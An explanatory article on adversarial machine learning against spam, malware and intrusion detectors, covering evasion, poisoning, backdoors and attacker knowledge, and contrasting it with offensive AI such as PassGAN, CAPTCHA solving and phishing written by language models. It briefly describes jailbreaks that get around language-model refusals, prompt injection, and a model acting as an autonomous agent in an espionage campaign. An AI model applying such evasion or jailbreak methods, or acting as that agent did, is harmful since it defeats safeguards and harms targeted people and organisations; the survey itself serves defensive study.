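# Adversarial machine learning against malware and intrusion detectors, and how it differs from using machine learning to attack

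## Detectors that learn, and the ways they can be attacked

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on models that learn from examples, and of defences against those attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Huang, Joseph and colleagues, defined it from the defender's side, as the study of machine learning that stays effective against an opponent. Computer security is one of its oldest subjects, because many programs that look for malware (malicious software), network intrusions, phishing pages and spam are security classifiers, which are models trained to decide whether a file, message, web page or piece of traffic is malicious.

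An attacker can mislead such a model through evasion, which means changing a malicious input so that the trained classifier accepts it, or through poisoning, which means tampering with the training data so that the resulting classifier makes errors. Both attacks target the model, unlike offensive AI, in which the attacker uses a learned model as a tool.

### How a security classifier is built

The older way to recognise a threat is by its signature, a pattern taken from a known case, such as a run of bytes in a file or a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the whole file. The detector compares each new file with its list of signatures and flags the matches. A good signature seldom flags a harmless file, and an analyst can see at once why it flagged a file, but it catches only threats that somebody has already seen. Biggio and Roli (2017) give an example from email in *Wild Patterns*,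 a history of the field. In 2005 spammers began to put their text inside images, where filters that read words could not detect it. Filter makers responded with hashes of known spam images and with software that extracts text from pictures. The spammers then added random noise to the images, which gave every copy a new hash.

Intrusion detection had the same limit. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) recounts that experts wrote rules describing normal behaviour and intrusions, but researchers turned to learning because the rules often missed new intrusions. A learned model generalises from many cases, so it can flag something that matches none of them exactly.

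Building a detector that learns starts with labelled samples, both malicious and harmless. The labels may come from people who sort the samples by hand, or from running the samples on a test system and watching the effect. Both methods can produce wrong labels. When Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek trained spam filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had volunteered to label, they had to allow for users who mislabelled messages by accident or on purpose, or who disagreed about what spam is.

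The next step converts each sample into numbers called features. A spam filter may use one number per word, 1 if the message contains the word and 0 if it does not. A file's features can come from static or dynamic analysis. Static analysis reads the file without running it. In the National Academies' *Adversarial Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity*, Yevgeniy Vorobeychik, a computer scientist at Washington University, described two static designs for PDF files, one based on contents such as author names, file size and Javascript tags, and the other on how the objects inside the PDF refer to each other. Dynamic analysis runs the file in a closed environment and records its behaviour, often as a sequence of API calls, which are the program's requests to the operating system, for instance to write to a file. Network detectors use features of packets and connections, such as their size,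 timing and destination. Detectors commonly combine features from different sources. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2020) cites a phishing detector that uses both the web address and properties of the server behind it.

The classifier works only on these numbers. Their possible values make up the feature space, while the working programs, messages and packets make up the problem space. Two different objects in the problem space can map to the same point in the feature space. In an example from *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010), a spam message reads "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and an innocent one reads "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both contain the same words, so a filter that uses only single words as features cannot tell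 them apart.

Training then searches for the parameters that make the fewest errors on the labelled samples. In the simplest and historically most common design, each feature *x*ᵢ receives a weight *w*ᵢ, and the classifier flags an input when

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ > *T*,

where *T* is a threshold. In a naive Bayes spam filter, the standard kind in the early 2000s, the weight of a word is in essence log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]. Words more common in spam push the score up and words more common in legitimate mail pull it down. Deep networks replace the sum with something far more complicated, but they too usually end in a score and a threshold.

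All of this relies on stationarity, the assumption that future inputs will come from the same distribution as the training data. Ordinary data drift from that distribution slowly, but an attacker can violate the assumption at will. Barreno and colleagues regard learning under those conditions as the central difficulty.

### Why the threshold is tight

The defender still has to choose *T*. A lower threshold catches more malware but also flags more harmless files. The share of harmless inputs that a detector flags is its false positive rate, and even a low rate can produce many false alarms. A detector that scans a million harmless files a day with a false positive rate of 0.1% raises 1,000 false alarms a day. If it also scans 100 malicious files that day and catches them all, 1,000 of its 1,100 alarms are false. Wenke Lee of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who moderated the National Academies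 panel, put false positives first among the problems that machine learning for security has to solve.

So defenders set the threshold high and miss more attacks as a result. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, measured this effect on a small collection of 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. They treated a blocked legitimate message as 10, 100 or 1,000 times as bad as a missed spam, reasoning that a spam in the inbox is a nuisance but a lost message may be a disaster. When no spammer was trying to evade it, a naive Bayes filter missed 94 spam messages at the lowest penalty, 124 at the middle and 165 at the highest.

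A high threshold also means an attacker has to change less to evade detection. In Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, the Hotmail filters had a false positive rate of 10%, partly because of the bad labels. When Lowd and Meek briefly tried 5%, the filters became easier to evade. In the example above, a 10% rate would mean 100,000 false alarms a day, so a commercial file scanner needs a much lower false positive rate than either.

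### From spam filters to a general question

Biggio and Roli trace the first work on adversarial machine learning to spam filtering, a decade before researchers found in 2014 that tiny changes to an image could fool a deep network. They call it a misconception that the field began in 2014, the date many later papers give.

Dalvi and colleagues observed that spam filters worked well at first and then failed because spammers adapted to them. They modelled this as a game with penalties on both sides. The spammer is penalised for each change to a message and gains if it gets through, so a spammer will not rewrite a message so heavily that it no longer sells anything. A simulated spammer with full knowledge of the filter, allowed to add up to 20 words per message, got all 481 spam messages through. A second filter, which took the spammer's best strategy into account, missed 93 and blocked no legitimate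 mail. However, the second filter was designed with exact knowledge of the strategy it faced, and the spammer did not know that the filter had changed. Over many rounds, the game never settled. Words that spammers had overused stopped helping them, the spammers dropped those words, the filter relearned them as innocent, and the cycle repeated.

Real spammers do not have the filter's weights, so Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how much an attacker could learn by submitting messages and seeing which ones the filter blocked. The attacker only needs to find one lightly altered message that passes, which does not require reconstructing the classifier. For classifiers that use a weighted sum of features, they proved that an attacker can come close to the least-altered message that passes, using a number of queries that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. With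 continuous features, the attacker can get as near to the minimum alteration as desired. With yes-or-no features, when every change counts equally, the attacker can stay within twice the minimum number of changes.

Their experiments on the Hotmail filters measured how many innocent words a spammer must add to get half of the currently blocked spam through. Random dictionary words made matters worse for the spammer, since so much spam already contained them. When the added words were common in news articles or ordinary English but rare in spam, 112 were enough against naive Bayes and 149 against a maximum entropy filter, which uses the same weighted sum but fits the weights differently. Neither attack required any queries to the filter. A spammer who could query the filter with test messages needed only 29 and 9 words, but finding them took more than 60,000 queries for each filter. A quicker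 search used a few thousand queries and needed 59 and 20 words.

The maximum entropy filter was the more accurate of the two on untouched mail, missing 31% fewer spam messages at the same false positive rate. But it was far weaker against an attacker who could query it, because it had put very large weights on a few words. Accuracy on ordinary data is therefore a poor guide to how well a classifier will resist attack. Lowd and Meek found only one remedy that worked, frequent retraining. The strongest attack cut the amount of spam the maximum entropy filter blocked by 99.94%, but by only 0.15% after the filter was retrained on attacked messages. However, the attacker in that test kept using the old word lists, so retraining protects a filter in practice only if defenders retrain faster than spammers find new words. Lowd and Meek said they were assuming, and hoping, that defenders could do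 this.

Barreno and colleagues took the question beyond spam in 2006. Their running example was an intrusion detection system that keeps learning from the traffic it monitors. They used "intrusion" for an attempt to compromise a computer system and "attack" for an attempt to compromise the learner meant to detect intrusions.

### A taxonomy of attacks

They sorted attacks along three axes. The first is influence: causative attacks alter the training data, while exploratory attacks work only on the finished model. The second is the kind of harm. An integrity attack lets something malicious through, while an availability attack causes so many errors, usually false positives, that the system becomes useless or gets in the way of legitimate users. The third, specificity, runs from targeted attacks on one chosen input to indiscriminate attacks, where any failure will do. Two options on each axis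 give eight classes, though specificity is a sliding scale. The table adapts Barreno and colleagues' 2010 examples for a spam filter.

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| **Training time, targeted** | Send harmless messages built from the words of one planned spam, so that the filter learns to accept it | Send spam that contains the words of one expected legitimate message, so that the filter learns to block it |
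| **Training time, indiscriminate** | Do the same for a spam with many variants, any of which may pass | Fill spam with everyday words until the filter blocks much of the normal mail |
| **Test time, targeted** | Reword one particular spam until the filter accepts it | Forge one person's address as the sender of a spam campaign, so that bounces and angry replies bury the inbox |
| **Test time, indiscriminate** | Try changes on many spam campaigns and keep whichever pass | Do the same to any of several inboxes in an organisation |

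Nelson and colleagues demonstrated training-time attacks in 2008 against SpamBayes, a popular open-source spam filter. They could make the filter unusable by controlling 1% of its training messages. A well-informed attack on a single expected email kept that email out of the victim's inbox 90% of the time.

The test-time availability cell is the least convincing, since flooding an inbox with replies hardly involves the model. Barreno and colleagues found few attacks of this type on learning components and suspected that an attacker who wants to cause a denial of service but cannot reach the training data has easier ways to do it. They did sketch one that fits better, against a system that blocks every host that sends intrusions. An attacker can send intrusions that appear to come from a legitimate host, and the system will then block that host.

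Later writers mostly call causative attacks poisoning and exploratory attacks evasion. The terms match closely but not exactly, because exploratory attacks also include probing a model just to learn about it. Biggio and Roli add privacy as a third kind of violation, where the attacker extracts information about the model, its users or its data. They also class backdoors as training-time integrity attacks. In a backdoor attack, the poisoned model behaves normally except on inputs that contain a trigger, a pattern the attacker chose.

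### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

A claim that a detector is robust, or that an attack defeats it, means little unless the reader knows what kind of attacker the researchers assumed. Biggio and Roli describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. They classify the goal by harm and specificity.

An attacker's knowledge of a detector has four components: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, and the parameters that training produced. In a white-box attack the attacker has all four. Few real attackers do, but the white-box case is useful as a rough worst case. In a black-box attack the attacker can at most submit inputs and observe the answers, which may be only a verdict or may include a score. Many experiments use an intermediate setting, called gray-box, in which the attacker typically knows the features and the type of algorithm but not the data or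 parameters.

Even a black-box attacker knows that a malware detector has learned from malware and harmless programs, and needs at least a rough idea of the features it uses. Biggio and Roli give the example of code that never executes. Adding it to a file may influence a static detector, but not one that judges files by their behaviour.

An attacker who lacks full knowledge of a detector can often use a surrogate model instead. The attacker collects data similar to the defender's, labels them by querying the target if possible, trains a model on them, and prepares attacks against that model. Attacks that also succeed against the real target are said to transfer. Barreno and colleagues report an early example from 2004, when John Graham-Cumming described training a second spam filter on the first one's verdicts and using it to find words that would get spam past the original. Biggio's group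 later showed that attacks on more complex, nonlinear classifiers also transferred with high probability, at least when the surrogate and target used the same algorithm on different data.

This makes secrecy an unreliable defence. Barreno and colleagues assume as standard practice that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, and they doubt that hiding the training data gains much. They also point out that a detector trained on data from many organisations learns about new threats sooner, but if every customer runs the same one, an attacker can obtain a copy and test an intrusion against it before using it. Training a separate detector at each site avoids this problem but gives each detector much less data to learn from.

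An attacker's capability is what they can change. Some attackers can alter the training data, while others can alter only their own inputs, and changes to those inputs must leave the malware working. With many static detectors, this means an attacker can add content to a file but cannot safely remove any. Biggio and Roli recommend testing a classifier against increasingly strong attacks, with more changes per file or more poisoned samples, and plotting how its performance falls. Two detectors with similar accuracy on clean data can have very different curves.

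They also recall a case where a mismatch between attack and detector misled researchers. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov tested their own PDF malware detector against the most aggressive evasion strategy they could think of, and it succeeded with only 0.025% of the malicious files. They suspected that the classifier's nonlinearity protected it, but the attack was suited to linear classifiers. After Biggio's group published an attack designed for nonlinear models, Šrndić and Laskov used it to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable too.

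## Machine learning as the target and machine learning as the tool

The spammer in Lowd and Meek's experiments attacked a learned model, the spam filter, using only a list of words. A fraudster who uses a language model, a program trained to produce text, to write a convincing fake letter from a bank has a learned model as the tool instead, and the target may be a person with no detector screening the letter. News reports may call both "AI attacks", but repairing the spam filter would not protect the person who received the letter.

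Attacks that involve machine learning can be classified by two questions: whether the attack exploits an error in a learned model (the target question), and whether the attacker uses a learned model as a tool (the tool question). The answer to one does not determine the answer to the other, so there are four combinations.

| | No learned model works for the attacker | A learned model works for the attacker |
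|---|---|---|
| **The attack exploits no error of a learned model** | Packed malware gets past a signature | A language model writes a phishing email that deceives a person |
| **The attack exploits an error of a learned model** | A spammer pads a message by hand so that a learned spam filter accepts it | A trained generator alters malware so that a learned classifier accepts it |

Packing can evade a malware signature without the attacker or the defender using machine learning. It compresses or encrypts a program's code and adds a short routine that restores the code when the program runs. The packed file contains different bytes, so a signature taken from the original no longer matches.

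Hand-made padding, by contrast, exploits the weights that the filter learned from its training mail.

A phishing email succeeds if a person believes it. If it also has to pass a learned spam filter, whether the filter is a target too is a separate question, because an email can deceive its reader without exploiting any weakness in the filter.

Machine learning is both the tool and the target when an attacker uses the trained generator, a model that has learned to make the classifier err.

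Specialists also count some attacks as adversarial machine learning even though the model makes no errors. An attacker may send a classifier thousands of queries to copy it, or to find out whether a certain file was in its training data, and get a correct answer every time. These attacks still depend on the model having learned from data.

### Five cases, and the software around the model

*Exploiting AI for Attacks* (Schröer, Pajola and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction. It uses the term "adversarial AI" for the field in which the model is the target, which most of the literature calls adversarial machine learning. In adversarial AI, an adversary seeks to exploit weaknesses specific to an AI model to reach some goal. Offensive AI is the deliberate use of an AI model to violate the security or privacy of any target, which may itself be an AI.

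The word "deliberate" excludes accidents, so a company whose badly configured model leaks customer records has not engaged in offensive AI, even though it has caused harm with AI. Schröer and colleagues also regard job losses and careless development as separate from offensive AI, although members of the public in an earlier user study they mention took the offensive potential of AI to mean these things.

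They then divide the field into five cases, C1 to C5, based on the two questions and on whether the attack targets a model or the ordinary software around it.

| Case | What the attacker exploits | Does a learned model work for the attacker? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Software around a model | No | A security bug in TensorFlow, a library for building models |
| C2 | A model | No | Simple rules of thumb for changing a message until a learned filter accepts it |
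| C3 | A model | Yes | A trained generator that produces malware a classifier accepts |
| C4 | Software around a model | Yes | DeepExploit, a program that uses machine learning to find and exploit weaknesses, turned on an AI system |
| C5 | Any other target | Yes | A language model that writes phishing emails tailored to the recipient |

The answer to the target question is yes only for C2 and C3, so only they count as adversarial AI. C3, C4 and C5 are offensive AI, so C3 is both. C1 belongs with packed malware in the cell where both answers are no. Packed malware used against a signature falls outside their scheme because neither the attacker nor the defender uses AI.

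People who treat a machine learning model and the system that contains it as the same thing tend to look for the wrong weaknesses. ChatGPT, for example, is a system made up of a language model and the software that prepares its input, runs safety checks and formats its output.

A commercial malware scanner is also a system in this sense. Besides a classifier, it may contain a signature list, code that opens archives and documents, a list of files the customer has exempted, and an update mechanism. An attacker who crashes the archive reader, or who uses a stolen password to add malware to the exempted files, defeats the product without causing a classifier error. Someone who claims to have "bypassed an AI antivirus" may therefore have attacked the classifier or another part of the product.

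Many attacks have several steps, and machine learning can be the target or the tool in some steps but not in others. An attacker might steal an engineer's password, use it to reach a detector's training data, and relabel some of the malware as harmless. The theft is an ordinary intrusion, but the relabelling is a poisoning attack on the detector. Classifying each step is usually more informative than classifying the whole campaign.

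### Neither term implies malice

"Adversarial" describes a relationship between two sides with opposed aims. The attacker need not be malicious or even a person. Much of the published work on evasion comes from researchers who attacked detectors to test them. Defenders also use the attacker's methods in adversarial training, where a classifier learns from attacked inputs with their correct labels.

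Schröer and colleagues hold that offensive techniques can also serve both attackers and defenders, even though the word "offensive" suggests harm. DeepExploit's makers intended it to automate penetration testing, in which an organisation has its own systems attacked to find vulnerabilities, but anyone else could use it on a system they have no permission to test.

The most confusing term in this vocabulary is "generative adversarial network", or GAN, which means a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator produces artificial examples, and the discriminator classifies examples as real or artificial. Training adjusts the discriminator to classify more accurately and the generator to produce examples that the discriminator mistakes for real ones. If training goes well, the generator's examples closely resemble the real data. "Adversarial" refers only to this contest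 between the two networks, so training a GAN, for example to produce pictures of furniture, is not in itself an attack.

GANs can also belong in more than one cell of the table. PassGAN learns from leaked passwords and produces likely guesses at new ones. It is only a tool, because a password is not a learned model. MalGAN produces malware examples meant to evade a malware detector, which puts it in the overlap. Adding the same examples, correctly labeled, to the detector's training data can also strengthen the detector. Schröer and colleagues describe a similar double use for DeepDGA, a GAN that invents internet domain names through which malware can contact its operator. Its output can help an attacker hide, and it can also harden the detectors that look for such names.

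Specialists use "adversarial learning" in two senses, so readers have to check which one a writer means. Lowd and Meek's 2005 paper *Adversarial Learning* is about querying spam filters, while *The Threat of Offensive AI to Organizations* (Mirsky, Demontis and colleagues, 2023) uses the phrase for the way a GAN trains.

### Other ways of drawing the line

The term "offensive AI" sometimes includes adversarial machine learning as well as the use of models as tools for attack. *A Survey on Offensive AI Within Cybersecurity* (Girhepuje, Verma and Raina, 2024) divides the subject into "offensive against AI" and "offensive using AI". The first category includes poisoning, evasion and prompt injection, in which text placed in data influences a language model that reads it. The second includes phishing, deepfakes and propaganda.

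Mirsky and colleagues also call both forms offensive AI, though they distinguish attacks using AI from attacks against AI and note that the latter are usually called adversarial machine learning. Schröer and colleagues cite the paper as an example of conflating the two terms. That seems a little harsh, because the paper describes the two forms separately and says in its introduction that an attacker with AI skills can do much more than fool or poison a model. The disagreement is about what to call the two forms together. Battista Biggio, who co-wrote *Wild Patterns*, also co-wrote this paper, so the broad usage is unlikely to reflect inexperience.

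The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy with the same main title as Huang and colleagues' paper, *Adversarial Machine Learning*. In the 2025 edition, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues define the term as attacks that exploit the "statistical, data-based nature" of machine learning systems. This definition is based on the weakness being exploited, whatever tools the attacker uses, so it closely matches the target question. They leave attacks on the platforms that run AI systems to older taxonomies of computer security, which excludes C1 and C4. They also exclude errors that a model makes without being attacked.

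A developer who downloads a model or dataset from a stranger takes on many supply-chain risks, most of them familiar from other software. Only those that work through the model's statistical properties, such as poisoned data or a planted backdoor, belong to adversarial machine learning.

One attacker goal in the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, "misuse enablement", borders on offensive AI. Makers of language models train them to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets around the refusal. An attacker with this goal wants to use the model as a tool but has to attack it first. The taxonomy covers the attack on the model's restrictions, whatever the attacker then does with the model.

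When an attacker jailbreaks a language model to write a phishing email, machine learning is first the target and then the tool. The jailbreak exploits an error in the model, and the attacker then uses the model to deceive a person. An attacker who has a model without restrictions can skip the jailbreak and produce the same email.

MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, maintains a catalogue of attackers' methods called ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems). MITRE (2023) presented it as a complement to ATT&CK, its older, general catalogue of attacks on computer systems. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, still describe ATLAS as covering attacks "targeting AI-enabled systems". By that description, attacks on AI would belong in ATLAS and attacks that use AI as a tool would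 belong in ATT&CK.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) groups techniques under 16 tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage, and most of them concern getting into an AI system, learning about it or damaging it. One technique, "Evade AI Model", explicitly includes getting malware past a learned detector. ATLAS goes further than NIST by including the software and accounts around the model. For example, it lists malicious code hidden in a model file, and stolen login details used to gain write access to models.

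Since March 2025, ATLAS has also listed "Generative AI" among the capabilities an attacker may obtain. The entry covers phishing text, deepfakes and malicious commands, none of which needs an AI system as its target. A related MITRE entry, *Generate Malicious Commands*, cites LAMEHUG, malware with which the hacking group APT28 used a language model, hosted on a public platform, as a tool. ATLAS also notes that the software used to attack an AI system need not itself be based on AI, so its compilers clearly see that whether AI is the target and whether it is the tool are separate questions, even though they do not sort their catalogue by them.

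ATT&CK also has a gap. The AI company Anthropic mapped onto it the techniques of 832 accounts it had banned that were associated with malicious cyber activity. Anthropic found that ATT&CK had no identifier for a model acting as an autonomous agent and making tactical decisions with little human input, as one did in an espionage campaign the company disrupted in November 2025.

### One term or two

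The best reason for a broad term is that an organisation has to defend itself against every method an attacker uses. The same group may write phishing emails with a language model and then disguise its traffic to evade a learned intrusion detector, and the security team has to defend against both from one budget.

Mirsky and colleagues listed 33 things an attacker could do with AI or with knowledge of it, and asked experts from industry, academia and government how much each one threatened an organisation. The list included both attacks on models and attacks that use models, which allowed a direct comparison between them. The experts judged 24 of the 33 to be significant threats. Evasion of intrusion detection ranked last among those 24, while both industry and academia ranked impersonation, for example with a faked voice or face, second.

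The ranking deserves some caution. It records opinions from 2022 at the latest, before language models had become common tools. Mirsky and colleagues suggest that evasion ranked low because attackers cannot access the training data, but many evasion attacks, including Lowd and Meek's word lists, do not need it.

A broad term also tends to cover more and more cases over time. The overview by Girhepuje and colleagues lists cryptominers, programs that earn cryptocurrency on other people's computers, among attacks on AI infrastructure. A cryptominer on a machine that normally trains models doesn't exploit a model's errors or need a model to work, so under the two questions it belongs with packed malware.

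The argument for narrow terms is that they help defenders locate the weakness. For example, a bank might read that offensive AI attacks on banks rose by half last year. Under the broad definition, the whole rise could be better-written phishing emails, and the banks' fraud classifiers might be as reliable as ever. The rise could also consist of transactions that people crafted to fool those classifiers without using any AI. The bank would need to respond very differently in the two cases, but it couldn't tell from the figure which one it faced.

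The narrow terms are clearly better for questions about detectors. A broad heading does little harm when the writer names its two branches and counts them separately, as both surveys largely do.

### Three hard cases

An attack can exploit a machine learning model even if the attacker does not know the model exists. Suppose someone who does not know how a scanner works alters a malicious file at random and submits each version until one passes. The scanner has two parts, a signature list and a classifier that gives each file a score between 0 and 1 and flags anything above 0.9. The original file matched a signature and scored 0.95. The version that passes matches no signature and scores 0.85. The attack exploited the classifier because the changes moved the file's score below the threshold.

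Suppose instead that the original had scored only 0.6, so the classifier missed it and only the signature caught it. The attacker's changes stopped the signature from matching, as packing would have done, but they didn't cause the classifier's error. In both cases, an outside observer sees only that the scanner flagged the original file and accepted the altered one. Only someone who can see the separate results, usually the scanner's maker, can tell whether machine learning was the target.

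Published definitions disagree about an attacker who is unaware of the model. Schröer and colleagues describe an adversary who seeks to exploit weaknesses specific to AI, which such an attacker can hardly be seeking to do. MITRE's *Craft Adversarial Data* defines adversarial data by its effect on the model, as inputs modified so that they produce the result the attacker wants. PromptRiskDB's *Manual Modification*, an unofficial copy of another ATLAS entry, includes trial and error until an input works, although it describes an attacker who may use some knowledge of the model. In NIST's taxonomy, a black-box attacker sometimes has no knowledge of the system, whereas Mirsky and colleagues' black-box attacker knows at least the model's task and the kind of features it uses.

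Whether an attack targeted machine learning can be judged by its result or by the attacker's intent, depending on the purpose. A defender should go by the result, because the classifier needs the same repair whether or not the attacker knew it existed. A workable rule is that machine learning was the target if the attacker's changes altered the model's classification. Someone who studies criminals' habits may prefer to go by intent, because going by the result would count everyone who has ever kept altering a file until a scanner passed it as practising adversarial machine learning.

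Suppose an attacker uses a language model to rewrite a program so that it escapes signatures, and the new version also gets past a classifier that the attacker never thought about. Machine learning was the tool, since a language model did the rewriting. The same rule determines whether machine learning was also the target, provided that the defender has the original program and can run it through the same classifier. If the classifier flagged the original but accepts the rewritten version, the rewriting caused the error, and the attack belongs in the overlap. If the classifier would have accepted the original as well, it already had a blind spot, and the language model was a tool against signatures only.

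Some attacks generate malicious code instead of modifying an existing sample. BlackMamba, a demonstration by the security company HYAS Labs, has a language model rewrite part of its malicious code each time the program runs. Schröer and colleagues describe it as able to bypass signature-based detection, as one would expect when the generated code has no fixed bytes to match. MITRE's remark that dynamically generated commands may be harder to detect also rests on the changing signature. Evading signatures is weak evidence that such code can fool a learned detector. A behavioural classifier looks at what a program does, and a program that records keystrokes has to record them however its code is written.

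Whether the attacker selected the result also matters. Someone who has a model rewrite a program once and gets past a classifier has been lucky. An attacker who produces a hundred versions, tests them all and keeps those that pass is searching for the classifier's errors. Both attacks exploit the classifier under the rule above, but the second is more worrying because the attacker can repeat the search after the defender retrains.

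A security company that alters malware samples to see which ones its own classifier misses is doing adversarial machine learning, even though its purpose is defensive, because the target is a machine learning model. The work falls under C2 if its engineers make the changes by fixed rules, and under C3 if they train a generator to find the changes.

It is harder to say whether that second test is also offensive AI, and Schröer and colleagues are not quite consistent on this. They describe offensive AI as the intentional use of AI to harm another entity, which would exclude testing one's own product. Yet they later place a defender's AI-powered tests in C3 and C4, both part of offensive AI, and say that offensive AI techniques can serve good ends.

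The inconsistency goes away if "offensive" describes a technique regardless of permission. A technique is offensive if using it without consent would violate somebody's security, and the owner's consent makes a particular use legitimate. Penetration testers already talk about their work this way. The two questions then classify attacks by how they work, and whether anyone has done wrong depends on a third question, about who agreed to the attack.

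### Different remedies

If machine learning is the target, the detector has a weakness that came from its training. Repairing it falls to the people who control the model. They can retrain the model on the inputs that fooled it, choose features that are harder to manipulate, check where the training data came from, or limit how many test queries a stranger can make. To test a repair, they can attack the new model and measure how much malware it misses at the same false positive rate as before.

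When an attack uses machine learning as a tool but doesn't target a machine learning system, the remedy depends on what the tool produced. Schröer and colleagues recommend multi-factor authentication against PassGAN's password guesses. It requires something besides the password, so it works equally well against guesses that a person typed in. If a criminal clones a manager's voice to request a payment, the company needs a rule that staff confirm large payments through a known telephone number. A more robust malware classifier would not help against either attack.

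According to Mirsky and colleagues, AI increases the coverage, speed and chance of success of attacks in these cases. One attacker can reach more victims in less time, with more convincing material. Defences that rely on attacks being rare or clumsy, such as training staff to spot phishing by its bad grammar, may stop working, while those that don't depend on the attacker's effort should hold up better.

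When an attacker uses machine learning as a tool, the company that hosts the model can also help stop the attack. It may notice the misuse and close the account, as Anthropic did with the 832 accounts it studied. It can do nothing about a spammer with a word list, or about an attacker who runs a freely available model on their own computer.

In C1 and C4, the weakness is in ordinary software. A bug in TensorFlow needs a patch, whether a person or a program like DeepExploit found it. Retraining the model that runs on TensorFlow would not fix the bug.

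When attackers use machine learning to evade a machine learning detector, defenders should usually fix the classifier first. An attacker who loses access to a trained generator may still find the same weakness by hand, though more slowly, and the classifier will still classify the altered malware as benign.

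## Machine learning used against people and ordinary systems

Researchers were training small models to do single tasks for an attacker years before a language model could write a convincing phishing email. Philippe Golle, of the Palo Alto Research Center, trained one to pass a test that websites used to keep out automated programs, and a later group trained another to guess passwords. Neither target contained a learned model, so both attacks are offensive AI but not adversarial machine learning.

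### Solving a CAPTCHA

A CAPTCHA is a test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Websites put one before a registration form, for example, to stop anyone from opening thousands of accounts automatically. *Asirra* (Elson, Douceur and colleagues, 2007) proposed a CAPTCHA that shows 12 photographs of cats and dogs and asks the visitor to pick out the cats. The photographs came from a collection of three million at Petfinder, a pet adoption service. In user studies, people succeeded 99.6% of the time, in under 30 seconds. The designers did not expect computers to manage the task without a major advance in machine vision.

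Golle (2008), in *Machine Learning Attacks Against the Asirra CAPTCHA*, used a fairly simple method and did much better than Asirra's designers had expected. He trained support-vector machines on the colours and textures of the cat and dog photographs. These classifiers look for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two groups of examples. They learn which combinations of colour and texture turn up more often in pictures of cats than in pictures of dogs, without needing to locate an ear or a tail, and place each new photograph on one side of the boundary or the other.

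The combined classifier identified 82.7% of single photographs correctly. A visitor has to get all 12 right, and if the errors are independent, the chance of that is 0.827¹², or about 10% (Golle gives 10.3%). The designers had estimated 0.2% for an attack by machine vision, which corresponds to roughly 60% accuracy per photograph, so a moderately better classifier raised the success rate about fiftyfold. A program can also keep requesting new photographs until it passes. Golle therefore advised caution about using Asirra without safeguards, and found that a partial-credit scheme the designers had added weakened it.

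The website compared the visitor's answers with the recorded species of each animal, and Golle's program got through by answering correctly. The website had no classifier to fool, so retraining could not have fixed Asirra. The flaw was the assumption that only people can tell cats from dogs.

Schröer and colleagues name Golle's paper as the first work on offensive AI. By 2019 an attacker no longer had to train a model to solve image CAPTCHAs. *Can Today's Machine Learning Pass Image-Based Turing Tests?* (2019) describes a trial of ready-made machine learning services on 10,500 CAPTCHAs containing about 100,000 images, and concludes that these services can pass them.

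### Guessing passwords

A well-run website stores a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A thief who copies the list cannot read the passwords, but can hash a guess and see whether the result appears on the list. Programs such as HashCat and John the Ripper check billions of guesses per second, so success depends on trying likely passwords early. These programs start from dictionaries and earlier leaks, then apply expert-written rules, such as joining two words or replacing letters with similar-looking numerals.

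In *PassGAN* (2017), Hitaj, Ateniese and colleagues wanted a model to find such patterns without any rules. They took the RockYou leak of 32.5 million passwords, kept those of at most ten characters, and trained a generative adversarial network on 80% of them. The generator turned 128 random numbers into a string of up to ten characters, and the discriminator had to distinguish these strings from leaked passwords.

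After 199,000 rounds of training, PassGAN's output resembled the leaked passwords even in their proportions. The password "123456" made up 0.98% of the training data and 1.01% of the output. The generator had also learned patterns such as names, names with numbers added, and words typed twice. It produced "pookypooky" after about 10⁸ guesses. An older neural network, which predicts a password one character at a time, gave "pookypooky" such a low probability that an attacker using that network would need an estimated 10²⁹ guesses to reach it.

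Hitaj and colleagues tested their model on the 1.98 million RockYou passwords that did not occur in its training data. A million guesses matched 0.4% of these, 100 million matched 6.7%, and 50 billion matched 34.2%. The same model matched 21.9% of unseen passwords from a LinkedIn leak, so it had learned habits that people share across websites.

Whether this beats hand-written rules depends on how many guesses the attacker can make. A standard HashCat rule set matched 31.8% of the RockYou test passwords with about 360 million different guesses, while PassGAN needed about 5 billion, 14 times as many, to do equally well. By then the rules had produced all their guesses, but PassGAN could continue. Adding 7 billion of its guesses to HashCat's raised the number of matches by 51% on RockYou and 73% on LinkedIn, to 48% and 30.6% of the test passwords. Part of that gain surely comes from making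 many more guesses. The experiment does not show what 7 billion guesses from a second set of rules would have added.

Language models have since overtaken GANs at guessing passwords. *Bridging the Gap* (2024), a survey of hacking tools that came out of research, describes PassGPT, which Rando and colleagues built in 2023 by training a small language model on leaked passwords. It recovered 41.9% of the passwords in its test set, compared with 23.3% for the best GANs.

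### From single-purpose tools to assistants

Golle's photograph classifier and PassGAN, which guesses passwords, were each built for one task, and someone had to collect suitable data, choose a design and train each of them. Schröer and colleagues contrast such tools with general assistants, such as a language model that drafts a phishing email on request. An attacker who uses an assistant needs no training data and little knowledge of machine learning, and can ask the same model to research a victim, write the email and fix a broken program.

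PassGAN was trained on stolen passwords and is good for little except guessing more of them, whereas a language model can write a persuasive letter that claims to be from a bank because it has learned to write letters in general. Its maker cannot remove that ability without making the model useless to legitimate users.

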